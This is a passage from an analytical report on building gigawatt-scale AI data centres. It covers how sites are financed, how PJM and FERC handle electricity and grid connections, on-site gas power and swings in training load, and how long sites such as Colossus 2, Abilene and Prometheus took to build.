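| Total | 1,428 MW | $15.2 billion | $10.6 million |

Google has Broadcom's role at Lake Mariner. If Fluidstack fails to pay its rent, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a final payment towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf, the site's developer. Google's support for each building starts only when that building's lease does, so until then lenders depend on TeraWulf's promise to finish construction. This may be why the loan's interest rate is 7.75%, well above the rate on the supported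 TPU loans.

The chip and building loans total about $45 billion per gigawatt, roughly three-quarters of it for chips. Developers also put in some of their own money, which brings the total close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang's estimate of up to $50 billion.

### Is money a limit?

Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that money was unlikely to be the first limit on growth. Investors lent nearly $50 billion for a programme that Anthropic had announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. They arranged much of the lending before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same financing structure for more than 20 GW by 2028.

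Anthropic sold shares in November at a higher price than expected, despite worries about an AI bubble, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic's closing announcement (2026). About $92 billion of the proceeds went to the company before fees. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

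*Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, an article The Information published as partner content, argues the opposite. It draws on a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, who have an interest in easier lending. Their remarks only partly support the headline. CoreWeave's Nick Robbins said lenders would always fund a project if a customer with a strong credit rating had signed a contract for it. Lambda's Charles Fisher called the difficulty "less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem", because sites take years to build and customers arrive much faster.

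These accounts largely agree that financing is available when a strong company signs or guarantees the contract, and harder to find otherwise. Anthropic is also a favourable case, since few companies have grown so fast. It is unclear how many more guarantees the strong companies can give. If all 20 GW needed as much debt per gigawatt as the first TPU deal, and Broadcom covered the same share, its guarantees would add up to about $580 billion, 20 times its present limit. The guarantees would shrink as customers paid, so Broadcom would never owe the full amount at once.

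**The cloud companies' own cash.** Total capital spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of US economic output. At the largest cloud companies, capital spending has grown about 70% a year and now takes up most of their operating profits. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, an October 2026 article in The Next Web, reports that Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on equipment and buildings than their businesses bring in after running costs. Both can borrow or cut back, so neither is close to failing, but they can no longer pay for this growth from their earnings alone. Google is also the guarantor of Anthropic's data centres.

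Some suppliers also finance their customers. Broadcom may lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to pay its chip rent, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The 9% interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash as it accrues. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and paid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Forlini also lists potential financing of $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Such loans can make demand look stronger than it is, because the supplier's own money funds part of its sales. They also concentrate risk. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would lose a major customer, its loans and the money it had to pay under its guarantee at once.

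Anthropic's customers brought in $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter, more than its computing bill of $9.9 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

**Cancellation clauses.** Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total, almost a quarter, is conditional or can be cancelled. These terms shift risk from Anthropic to its suppliers. SpaceX, for example, could lose, on three months' notice, a customer that provides a third of its revenue.

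**The falling value of chips.** Lenders worry about how long chips stay valuable, since the usual accounting estimate is only six years. Epoch AI notes that chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which would lower an existing chip's value by 23% a year. The table compares that rate with a much faster fall, assuming that the TPU racks start out worth $34.5 billion and that Anthropic repays the debt in five equal yearly payments at 6% interest.

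| Years after delivery | Debt remaining | Value of racks, falling 23% a year | Value of racks, halving every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $28.4 billion | $26.5 billion | $17.3 billion |
| 2 | $21.9 billion | $20.4 billion | $8.6 billion |
| 3 | $15.0 billion | $15.7 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 4 | $7.7 billion | $12.1 billion | $2.2 billion |

If the racks lose value at the historical rate, they stay worth nearly as much as the debt throughout. If their value halved every year, the debt would come to exceed it by about $13 billion, which is within Broadcom's limit, but the B lenders would lose all their money. Rental prices in late 2026 suggest a slow decline, and CoreWeave's Robbins said even much older Nvidia chips still earn good returns. But Anthropic would be most likely to default during a slump in demand for AI, when used chips would also sell for the least.

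By a rough calculation, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $84 billion a year until the end of 2030 to cover its costs, roughly a quarter more than its third-quarter rate. Its commitments before then come to $451.6 billion, and its other costs, at the third-quarter rate, would add about $130 billion. Revenue would not have to cover all of this, because Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and the share sale added about $92 billion. The calculation ignores taxes, interest and new commitments, which Anthropic keeps signing. Still, the company could survive a sharp slowdown in growth, but a lasting fall in revenue would put it in serious trouble.

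A lack of money is therefore unlikely to stop the leading companies in 2027, as long as their revenue holds up and their guarantors remain financially sound, but it could become a limit soon afterwards. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading AI companies use most of the world's chips, continued fourfold growth would require total capital spending to more than double every year. With spending at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, the world could afford those increases only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

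## Getting a gigawatt of electricity to one site

At full load, a gigawatt site uses about as much power as 800,000 average American homes. In much of the United States, arranging that much electricity for one site takes longer than constructing the buildings, so some companies build their own power plants.

### From the power plant to the chip

Power is voltage times current, and the heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current. Grids therefore carry large amounts of power at high voltage to keep the current low. At 500 kilovolts (kV), a gigawatt needs about 1,150 amps in each of a line's three phases. An accelerator runs at about one volt, so one chip that uses a little over a kilowatt takes roughly the same current. Most of the equipment between the line and the chips lowers the voltage in stages or keeps the chips running when part of the supply fails.

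| Step | What it does | Typical wait for new equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant | generates at roughly 10–25 kV | several years for a large gas turbine |
| Step-up transformer | raises the voltage for the line | 144 weeks |
| High-voltage line | carries the power, often at 230–765 kV | 4–8 years |
| Substation | lowers the voltage to a few tens of kV | 128 weeks for the main transformer |
| Site transformers | lower it to a few hundred volts | months to more than a year |
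| Backup | batteries cover the first minutes, diesel generators the rest | a year or two for large generators |
| Rack | converts to direct current, then to about one volt at the chip | comes with the servers |

The two figures in weeks are averages for the second quarter of 2025 from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. The range for lines comes from the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) and applies to advanced economies. The waits overlap, so a company that orders everything on the first day waits only for the slowest item.

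Developers can skip some of these steps by buying an old factory or power station that still has a substation and a power line. Sites used mainly for training can also spend less on backup power than sites that answer customers' requests, because a training run regularly saves its progress and can restart from the last save after a power cut.

### Energy, peak capacity and connection

A region said to be short of power may generate too little energy over the year, have too few power plants to meet peak demand, or lack the lines and transformers to reach a new customer.

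Yearly energy is the easiest of these to supply. A gigawatt site that runs at an average of 70% of capacity uses 6.1 terawatt-hours a year, or about 0.14% of US generation. Data centres of all kinds used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and a government report cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* projects 6.7% to 12% by 2028. Existing plants could generate much more than they do. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris et al., 2025), a Duke University study, found that average demand on the main US grids was about 53% of the peak.

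Supplying a new gigawatt is harder at peak demand, on the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, because nearly every available plant is already running. The added demand then needs a new gigawatt of supply plus a reserve. Even with enough plants, the nearest line or transformer may already be at capacity.

Shortages of yearly energy, peak capacity and grid equipment need different remedies. A solar farm adds yearly energy but doesn't help on a winter morning before sunrise. A four-hour battery helps meet peak demand without generating any electricity, and neither helps a site that is still waiting for its transformer.

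### The shortfall at PJM

PJM, the largest US grid operator, runs the high-voltage grid and the wholesale electricity market for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. Besides buying energy hour by hour, it holds auctions that pay power plants to promise to be available in a future year. PJM credits each plant with only part of its capacity, based on how reliably it runs when the grid is under most strain.

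In July 2026, PJM (2026) announced the results for the year that starts in June 2028:

Capacity bought in the auction: 138,318 MW

Capacity that some utilities arranged themselves: 10,864 MW

Shortfall: 6,831 MW

PJM needed about 156,000 MW from the auction and fell 4.4% short. The previous auction had fallen short by about 6,500 MW, the first time the whole region had missed its requirement.

A shortfall of this kind makes it more likely, though not certain, that PJM will have to cut customers off if several plants fail during the same cold spell. PJM's requirement is the amount of capacity at which it expects to run out of power once in ten years. It still has 14.7% more capacity than its forecast peak demand. Utility Dive reported that the previous auction left a margin of 14.8%, compared with a target of 20%.

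The auction attracted very little new supply. Forecast peak demand rose by about 2,000 MW from one auction to the next, but new plants and upgrades to old ones added only 525 MW. Most of the other additions came from existing plants that received better reliability ratings, switched from coal to gas, or had skipped the previous auction.

Higher prices did not bring much more capacity. A megawatt of capacity cost $28.92 a day in the 2024/25 auction, according to EUCI, a training company for the power industry. In the latest auction, the price reached the $325 cap that PJM had agreed with state governors. It would have been $554.72 without the cap, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*. The cap may have discouraged some investors, but even at a higher 2026 price, developers could not have finished plants that take five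 years to build in time for 2028. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy said the auction system "doesn't work to bring online new capacity" (Howland (2026), *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*).

Other customers share the cost. PJM's independent market monitor attributed nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four capacity auctions to data centres (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*).

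All these numbers depend on forecasts of how many data centres will open, which have been unreliable. PJM planned a "backstop" purchase of about 6,800 MW to fill the gap. By November, it might need as little as 630 MW because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large customers, according to Jefferies analysts quoted in Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). One cause of inflated forecasts is that a developer may ask several utilities for power and build in only one place. In *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts*, the R Street Institute welcomes the extra time the lower forecasts give suppliers and calls for PJM to check utilities' numbers more closely. The revision removes most of the evidence for an immediate shortage of plants in PJM. The long-run forecast was still very high in August, when PJM said data centre demand could grow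 by 70 GW by 2038 (Howland, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, 2026).

### The queue and the new rules

Interconnection starts with a study. The grid operator or utility adds the proposed plant or customer to a computer model of the grid and looks for lines and transformers that would overload, including when another line has failed. It then lists the upgrades needed and decides who pays for them. If one applicant drops out, the flows in the model change, and the operator may have to repeat other applicants' studies.

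This has created long queues of power plants waiting to connect to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical US plant finished in 2023 took about five years to go from requesting a connection to selling power. The grid operator PJM has been working through its backlog and, according to Utility Dive, expected to review another 63,000 MW of requests through 2026. Many of those plants will never open, because developers also file requests for projects they later abandon.

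Large customers usually apply to their local utility for a connection, and the rules vary by location. In October 2025 the US energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to consider standard rules for connecting customers above 20 MW. FERC had until then left most such connections to the states, and the extent of its authority over them is still disputed.

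FERC acted first on data centres built beside a power plant. In December 2025 it found PJM's rules for them unclear and unfair, and ordered PJM to offer new kinds of grid service. A customer with ordinary "firm" service can draw its full amount of power at any time, so it often has to wait until every upgrade is complete. With "non-firm" service, it can connect earlier if it accepts interruptions. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that a site that generates most of its own power could avoid expensive upgrades this way. In June 2026 FERC accepted some of the terms for three new services (Troutman Energy Report, 2026).

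On the same day in June, FERC gave PJM and other grid operators 60 days to defend their existing rules for large customers in general or propose better ones, according to the law firm White & Case. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested defining "large" as a peak of 50 MW or more at one site.

PJM had already tried to write its own rules. In January 2026 its board said large new customers could either bring their own new generation and get a faster review, or connect without it and accept power cuts when the grid ran short. In July PJM added a registry of large customers to improve its forecasts. It also decided to buy the missing capacity itself because it did not trust a voluntary scheme to deliver enough.

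In September, FERC approved only part of PJM's backstop purchase because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the sale it had planned to open on 30 September (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). In October, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to cut off customers that lack matching generation, saying it intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

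Under its November proposal, PJM would study new power plants and large customers together in a one-year review (Howland (2026), *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A joint study makes sense because a plant and a data centre in the same area can partly offset each other's effect on the lines. But the review would not shorten the waits for transformers and lines, and after fourteen months of rule-making, developers in PJM still cannot be sure which terms will apply.

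### Generating power on site

A site with its own power plant can start operating before the grid connection is ready. Nearly all the plants built for this purpose burn natural gas, so the site needs a large gas pipeline instead of a large power line.

Large gas turbines are the most efficient choice, especially in combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat to drive a second turbine. They are also the hardest to get. GE Vernova, one of three companies that dominate the market, said in December 2025 that it expected to end the year with about 80 GW of orders and reservations, stretching into 2029.

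Data centres have therefore turned to smaller machines. SemiAnalysis estimated in December 2025 that small turbines and reciprocating engines cost roughly $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt, with waits of one to three years. Reciprocating engines work like very large truck engines. They handle changes in output well, but a gigawatt takes dozens or hundreds of them, and each needs regular maintenance. Some companies rent turbines on trailers, which can start running within weeks of arrival.

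Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They cause less local air pollution, and SemiAnalysis put their price at about $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt. Their main attraction is fast delivery, and Bloom Energy, the largest supplier, says it can deliver 50 MW in 90 days. Batteries supply power when a turbine fails or demand jumps.

Suppose a gigawatt site buys 1.25 GW of small on-site turbines, including spares, at $2,000 per kilowatt. The turbines cost $2.5 billion, compared with the roughly $45 billion per gigawatt that lenders provided for Anthropic's chips and buildings. Repaying the $2.5 billion over ten years at 10% interest costs about $410 million a year. With gas at $4 per million British thermal units and typical efficiency for small turbines, fuel adds about $230 million a year. The total is around $105 per megawatt-hour before maintenance,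 which is more than many large customers pay for grid power.

A gas plant needs an air permit before construction if it will emit more than a set amount of pollution. To get the permit, the developer has to model the plant's effect on local air and show that it will install suitable controls, which can take a year or more. Trailer-mounted turbines have caused disputes because companies have sometimes treated them as temporary equipment that doesn't need this permit.

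Nuclear power will come later, if at all. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, has received the first US construction permit for a small modular reactor, a 300 MW design for its Clinch River site. But TVA has "not yet decided" whether to build the reactor (DiGangi, 2026, *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff*). A gigawatt would take at least four such reactors. The last two large reactors completed in the United States, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion for 2.2 GW and came online seven years late.

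### How Colossus 2 gets its power

Colossus 2 is just north of the Mississippi border, and most of its generating capacity is across the border in Southaven, at a former power station site. SpaceXAI began with temporary turbines there and is replacing them with a permanent plant. In July 2026, it agreed with Mississippi's environmental regulator to remove the temporary turbines by July 2027 (Strebig, 2026, *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap*).

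The permanent plant will have 41 turbines and a capacity of 1.2 GW. Mississippi has upheld the plant's air permit, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). Morales reported in September that SpaceXAI was still building the plant and needed it to bring its systems fully online.

On 29 November 2026 Musk wrote that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA's grid at 500 kV, and that this would supply "almost a gigawatt of additional power". TVA had confirmed much less by then. On 20 August its board approved a request for more than 100 MW from MZX Tech, the SpaceXAI affiliate that owns the land. TVA's Dan Pratt said the affiliate would be a direct customer, pay a new, higher rate for data centres, and build the necessary lines and transformers itself. Voltgrid News found no TVA statement about a 500 kV link or a gigawatt.

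Two days later, Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported that the site had connected and that TVA promised to keep power reliable and affordable for its other customers. This is good evidence that the site is drawing some power, but weaker evidence of how much, since a connection built for a gigawatt can carry far less at first and a small local outlet may have repeated Musk's number.

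| Supply | Capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Memphis's city utility | under 160 MW, shared with Colossus 1 | operating in August 2026 |
| Southaven gas plant | 1,200 MW | permitted; under construction in September 2026 |
| TVA, amount approved | more than 100 MW | approved in August 2026 |
| TVA, amount according to Musk | almost 1,000 MW | reported as connected on 1 December 2026 |

At full load, the site would need about 1,740 MW, including 1,246 MW for IT equipment and the rest for cooling and other overhead. The finished gas plant and the city's entire supply would together provide 1,360 MW, enough for the site's average use but not for full load. Temporary turbines may fill the gap for now. A full gigawatt from TVA would raise the total to about 2,360 MW, leaving room for turbine failures and some expansion.

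That much power would not be enough for the doubling that Musk expected by early January. The doubled site would need around 3.5 GW at full load, or 3 GW if it were as efficient as the best cloud companies' buildings. Either SpaceXAI has more generation than these sources describe, or the site will run well below its capacity, or the forecast is too optimistic. AIAIAI.FYI's map, which uses Epoch AI's data from 18 November, lists a planned 2,065 MW for the whole site by late February 2027, which the supplies in the table could cover.

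### Why the load swings within seconds

In a large training run, each chip does its share of the arithmetic, then exchanges results with the others, and none can start the next step until the exchange is complete. Chips use much less power while they wait or communicate. Since they all pause together, the site's power demand drops and jumps back every few seconds or faster.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse et al., 2025) describes this pattern using production data from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. Meta saw the same pattern when training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports sudden changes in power use, on the order of tens of megawatts, when all the chips paused or restarted together. The swings grow with the size of the training run. The International Energy Agency has observed swings larger than half of rated capacity, which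 at a gigawatt site would mean a change of more than 500 MW within a second.

A grid has to match supply and demand continuously. If demand drops suddenly, generators speed up slightly and the grid's frequency rises until their controls reduce output. Gas turbines take minutes to make a large change, so they cannot follow demand that rises and falls every second. A small private grid, like the one that first supplied Colossus 2, also has few other machines to absorb the change.

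A second danger arises when a training run pauses at regular intervals. Generators in distant parts of a large grid can swing against one another, typically between once every ten seconds and about once a second, and long turbine shafts have natural frequencies at which they twist. Pauses that repeat at one of these frequencies can amplify the movement, just as well-timed pushes send a child's swing higher. Choukse and colleagues warn that this could physically damage grid equipment.

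Grid operators also have to handle the sudden loss of a large load. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia briefly disturbed the voltage, and about 1,500 MW of data centres switched themselves to backup power almost at once. According to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, operators had to act to bring the voltage back down. That load was spread across dozens of buildings housing ordinary data centres, but a single AI site can now be as large as all of them together.

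Engineers can smooth the load at several points:

| Method | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Software | runs extra arithmetic during pauses | wastes electricity |
| Controls in the accelerator | set a minimum power and limit how fast it changes | waste electricity and may slow the job |
| Capacitors in the rack | store energy for a fraction of a second | too small for long pauses |
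| Batteries at the site | charge during pauses and discharge at peaks | cost money and space |

The first two waste electricity. Suppose a training run uses 1,000 MW for 80% of the time and 400 MW during pauses, an average of 880 MW. If the chips never go below 800 MW, the swing shrinks from 600 to 200 MW, but average use rises 9% to 960 MW. At $100 per megawatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $70 million a year.

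Nvidia put capacitors in the power supplies of its GB300 racks and says the full set of power-smoothing features cuts peak demand from the grid by up to 30%. The capacitors hold 65 joules per GPU, enough to offset a one-kilowatt drop for 0.065 seconds. They can absorb the fastest changes, but a pause of one or two seconds requires more energy storage.

Batteries can cover those pauses with very little stored energy. A 500 MW swing that lasts one second involves 139 kilowatt-hours, about as much as two electric car batteries hold. But delivering that energy at 500 MW takes hundreds of container-sized batteries, which barely discharge. The same batteries can also power the site through a short fault, which helps to justify their cost. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining methods because no single method handles every speed and size of swing well.

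### How much load the grid could take if sites were flexible

Grids have spare capacity in most hours of the year, so a site that can cut its use in the few tightest hours needs fewer new plants. Norris and colleagues estimated how much constant new demand 22 US grid areas could take without raising their highest past peaks, if the new customers cut their use whenever the total would otherwise go over:

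| Share of yearly consumption given up | New load the grids could take | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

Most of the cuts are partial. At 0.5%, PJM's area alone could take 18 GW, more than twice its 2028/29 shortfall.

These figures are upper limits. The study compared demand with past peaks and did not check whether the lines near a particular data centre could carry the power. Existing plants would also run for more hours, and any of them could be down for maintenance in a season when grids used to have plenty of spare capacity. If demand from homes, factories and cars also grows, it will use some of the same spare capacity.

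The cost of flexibility to the data centre looks small. A gigawatt of computing rents for about $12 billion a year, so giving up 0.5% of it costs $60 million if the company loses the work. PJM's capacity charge for a gigawatt is $119 million a year at the cap of $325 per megawatt-day. A customer that could avoid the charge through flexibility would save more than it lost, even before counting the benefit of an earlier connection.

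Companies may still refuse to cut their power use during grid peaks. Peaks on summer afternoons fall in business hours, when demand for AI services is also highest, so a cut could affect paying customers. Training is easier to slow down. In a 2025 test in Phoenix, the company Emerald AI reduced the power of a 256-GPU cluster by 25% for three hours while keeping the most urgent jobs running at acceptable speed. The cluster was tiny compared with Colossus 2, and its mix of jobs included some that could wait. Companies that don't want to slow their chips can run generators or batteries instead, though air permits usually limit how long backup diesels may run.

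### Is electricity the binding limit?

Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI found in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that electricity would limit training runs sooner than chips, data or communication delays. Nadella worried in 2025 about having chips but no finished building to put them in, which also suggests a power limit, although a missing building is as much a construction problem as a power problem. FERC's Judy Chang spoke of a "grid reliability crisis" after PJM's first shortfall, according to Utility Dive.

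By the end of 2025, Epoch AI had become more optimistic. It argued that the United States could supply the power through gas, solar panels with batteries, and flexible demand, and that AI companies could easily afford it because electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of running an AI data centre. The table sets the cost for a gigawatt site, running at 70% of capacity on average, beside the $12 billion a year for which its computing would rent:

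| Item | Cost per year | Share of $12 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour | $0.31 billion | 2.6% |
| Electricity at $100 | $0.61 billion | 5.1% |
| Electricity at $200 | $1.23 billion | 10.2% |
| PJM capacity charge at the cap | $0.12 billion | 1.0% |
| PJM capacity charge without the cap | $0.20 billion | 1.7% |

Paying $200 per megawatt-hour instead of $50 adds about $920 million a year, while a month's delay costs $1 billion in lost rent. A company that can open one month earlier could pay four times the usual price for a year of electricity and still come out slightly ahead. Grid upgrades are also cheap compared with a delay. Voltgrid News reports that SpaceX says it would pay $3.6 billion for them at a planned 6 GW site in Arizona, or $0.6 billion per gigawatt.

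This comparison is strong evidence that the price of electricity will not stop AI companies, but weaker evidence that they can get as much as they want by paying enough. Turbine and transformer manufacturers need years to expand production, and they hesitate to do so if they think the boom may end. A company that pays more for a turbine may just get one that would have gone to another buyer. In PJM's capacity auctions, for example, much higher prices brought in little new supply.

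Across the US, developers planned to add 64 GW of generation and batteries in 2025, according to the US Energy Information Administration, but more than half was solar. Solar supplies only 1% of PJM's committed capacity for 2028/29, because much of its output comes when the grid is not under strain.

Colossus 2 is the best evidence for the optimists. It passed a gigawatt of IT power about 13 months after its first 110,000 chips, mostly on gas turbines and before any large grid connection. In exchange, SpaceXAI accepted expensive power, temporary machines and a long permit dispute. The approach may be harder to repeat as more companies look for the same turbines. Electricity has clearly affected where companies build and how long they wait. There is much less evidence that it has limited the total computing they install, since chipmakers have kept selling all the accelerators they can make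 and companies have found power for most of them.

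## How long a site takes to build, and what can stop it

xAI, now SpaceXAI, had Colossus 1 running after 122 days. Meta started clearing land in Louisiana for Hyperion, its next giant site, in December 2024, and Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects that the first chips there will start at the end of 2028. The other gigawatt sites fall between these extremes. They took eight to sixteen months to get their first chips running and another eight to thirteen to reach a gigawatt. Late power plants explain some of the longest waits, and local opposition now stops some projects before construction starts.

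### From bare land to working chips

Crews clear and level the land, pour foundations, and put up the frame and roof. They then install cooling units, transformers and generators outside, and pipes and cables inside. Once power and cooling work, technicians bring in the racks, connect them to the network and test everything together, which engineers call commissioning. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is finished, unless cooling or power equipment is still missing then.

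Much of this work can overlap. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe finished the first building's shell in December 2024. That month it also ordered ten gas turbines and began clearing land for a power plant, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects. The building opened in September 2025. An existing 200 MW substation could supply it, so it didn't have to wait for the plant, which Crusoe finished in January 2026.

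Filling a building with chips takes time too. Oracle began delivering racks to Abilene in June 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that getting the first building's 50,000 chips running took about three months. At Colossus 1, xAI went from receiving racks to training in only 19 days, according to Ambition Capital's investor newsletter *The Race for the Warm Shell*. xAI used a former Electrolux factory, so its 122-day build time doesn't include putting up a building.

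To save time on the buildings at Prometheus, its site in Ohio, Meta put many of the chips in tents, which Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s Dual-Track Data Center Strategy* describes as aluminium frames with a weatherproof fabric cover. Meta began clearing land for one group of tents in June 2025, and one tent had a roof by mid-October. But that group had to wait for a gas plant, which Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* projected would not be fully running until around 30 November 2026.

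A finished tent without power looks much like a working one from above, but infrared drone video showed the difference on 31 August. In one group of six tents, four had hot roof vents and two had cold ones. The gas plant beside them was running at 69% of its capacity, about what four of the six tents would need.

### How long the largest sites took

Epoch AI measures build times using three dates: the start of land clearing or construction, the first sign that a building is running, and the first evidence of 1 GW of facility power. In November 2025, it estimated that the sites it tracked would take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start to 1 GW, and said that two years or less was possible (Epoch AI, 2025). These times depended on forecasts because none of the sites had reached 1 GW by then.

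The current site records give actual dates for three sites, though some of the dates are still estimates:

| Site | Construction start | Start to first power | First power to 1 GW | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 8 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | 16 months | 9 months | 25 months |
| Abilene | May 2024 | 16 months | 13 months | 29 months |
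| Hyperion (projected) | December 2024 | 48 months | none | 48 months |

Only Colossus 2 took less than two years, and SpaceXAI started with an existing building there too. Hyperion has no gap between first power and 1 GW because Epoch AI assumes all nine main buildings will start when two gas plants do. Satellite images from September 2026 already showed three finished buildings with nearly complete cooling. If Meta finds another source of power, it could switch some of them on much earlier.

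The choice of start date can change these totals a lot. Epoch AI counts from the first land clearing at New Carlisle, while DataCenterNews US's *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) says construction began in September 2024. Counting from then, the site took 18 months to reach a gigawatt instead of 25. The start of Prometheus is even harder to date. According to GlobeSt (2026), it began as an ordinary data centre in 2017, and Meta turned it into an AI site in early 2025.

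The end date is also uncertain. High-resolution images are infrequent, so a site may pass a gigawatt weeks before anyone notices. Companies also differ in what they call "operational": Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, points out that some use the word when only one phase is running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four working buildings at Abilene on 17 April. Five days later, Oracle said 200 MW was running, which is the capacity of two buildings. Epoch AI then changed its date for the other two to late May, but Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reported they were still offline in June.

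A much larger sample suggests that construction is getting faster. *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), by SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, covers 138 US projects due to open in 2025. The median project took five months less than earlier ones, and large projects were about as fast as small ones. But the projects averaged only 65 MW, so they are weak evidence about gigawatt sites. SynMax also left extreme delays out of its medians, which makes construction look more predictable than it is.

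### When five sites were supposed to reach a gigawatt

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when each of five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power. Its later rankings use IT power, so a site can be above 1 GW in the forecast but below it in a ranking. The table converts between the two using a separate ratio for each site. Most of these ratios are the site's planned facility power, taken from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*, divided by its planned IT power, taken from Epoch AI. The AIAIAI.FYI map is itself based on Epoch AI's data.

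| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | IT power and date | Ratio | Facility power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 910 MW, March 2026 | 1.2 | 1,090 MW | about 2 months late |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 946 MW, June 2026 | 1.35 | 1,280 MW | up to 4 months late |
| Fairwater Atlanta, in Fayetteville | March 2026 | 636 MW, June 2026 | 1.35 | 860 MW | not reached |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 MW, November 2026 | 1.3 | 880 MW | not reached |
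| Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW, November 2026 | 1.4 | 1,150 MW | about 4 months late |

Three of the five sites have passed a gigawatt, all of them late. Cleanview's satellite analysis also indicates that New Carlisle reached a gigawatt in March. At Abilene, the third and fourth buildings were due to be finished in March 2026, according to permits, but opened at least two months later. Cleanview also cites a report in The Information that problems with power and cooling equipment took Abilene offline for days at a time during its first winter.

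Fairwater Atlanta missed for a different reason. Epoch AI had called it a borderline case and now expects no growth beyond 636 MW of IT power, according to *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. Two more buildings are going up on the campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will use them.

Prometheus is the furthest behind its forecast. Epoch AI now expects it to pass a gigawatt in April 2027, eleven months after the forecast date. In January 2026, GlobeSt reported that Epoch AI expected the site to have more than 1,360 MW by late 2026, about 50% more than it has now.

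Epoch AI has also lowered its estimates of Prometheus's past capacity. It now estimates that Prometheus had only 419,000 H100-equivalents from January 2026 until the summer, while New Carlisle had 471,000 and then 686,000. Prometheus was therefore probably never the largest site, although Epoch AI's June list of the largest sites over time put it first twice. Removing it from the list changes which site led in those months but has little effect on the long-run growth rate.

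Epoch AI forecast computing capacity more accurately. It predicted that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and its estimate for late November was 1,475,000. Some of its later forecasts were too cautious. In August, it expected no further growth at Colossus 2 until February 2027, but by late November it had raised its estimate of the site's power by 300 MW. A forecast for one site can easily be wrong by several months in either direction, and by a year or more if the site depends on an unfinished power plant.

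### Will longer projects slow growth?

In 2025, Epoch AI published an argument that growth in AI companies' computing capacity would soon slow down. Investors don't know how much a far larger investment will earn, so they prefer to increase spending in steps of perhaps ten times and check the returns after each one. Larger steps also take longer to complete:

| What a company has to do | Investment in computing | Time needed |
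|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

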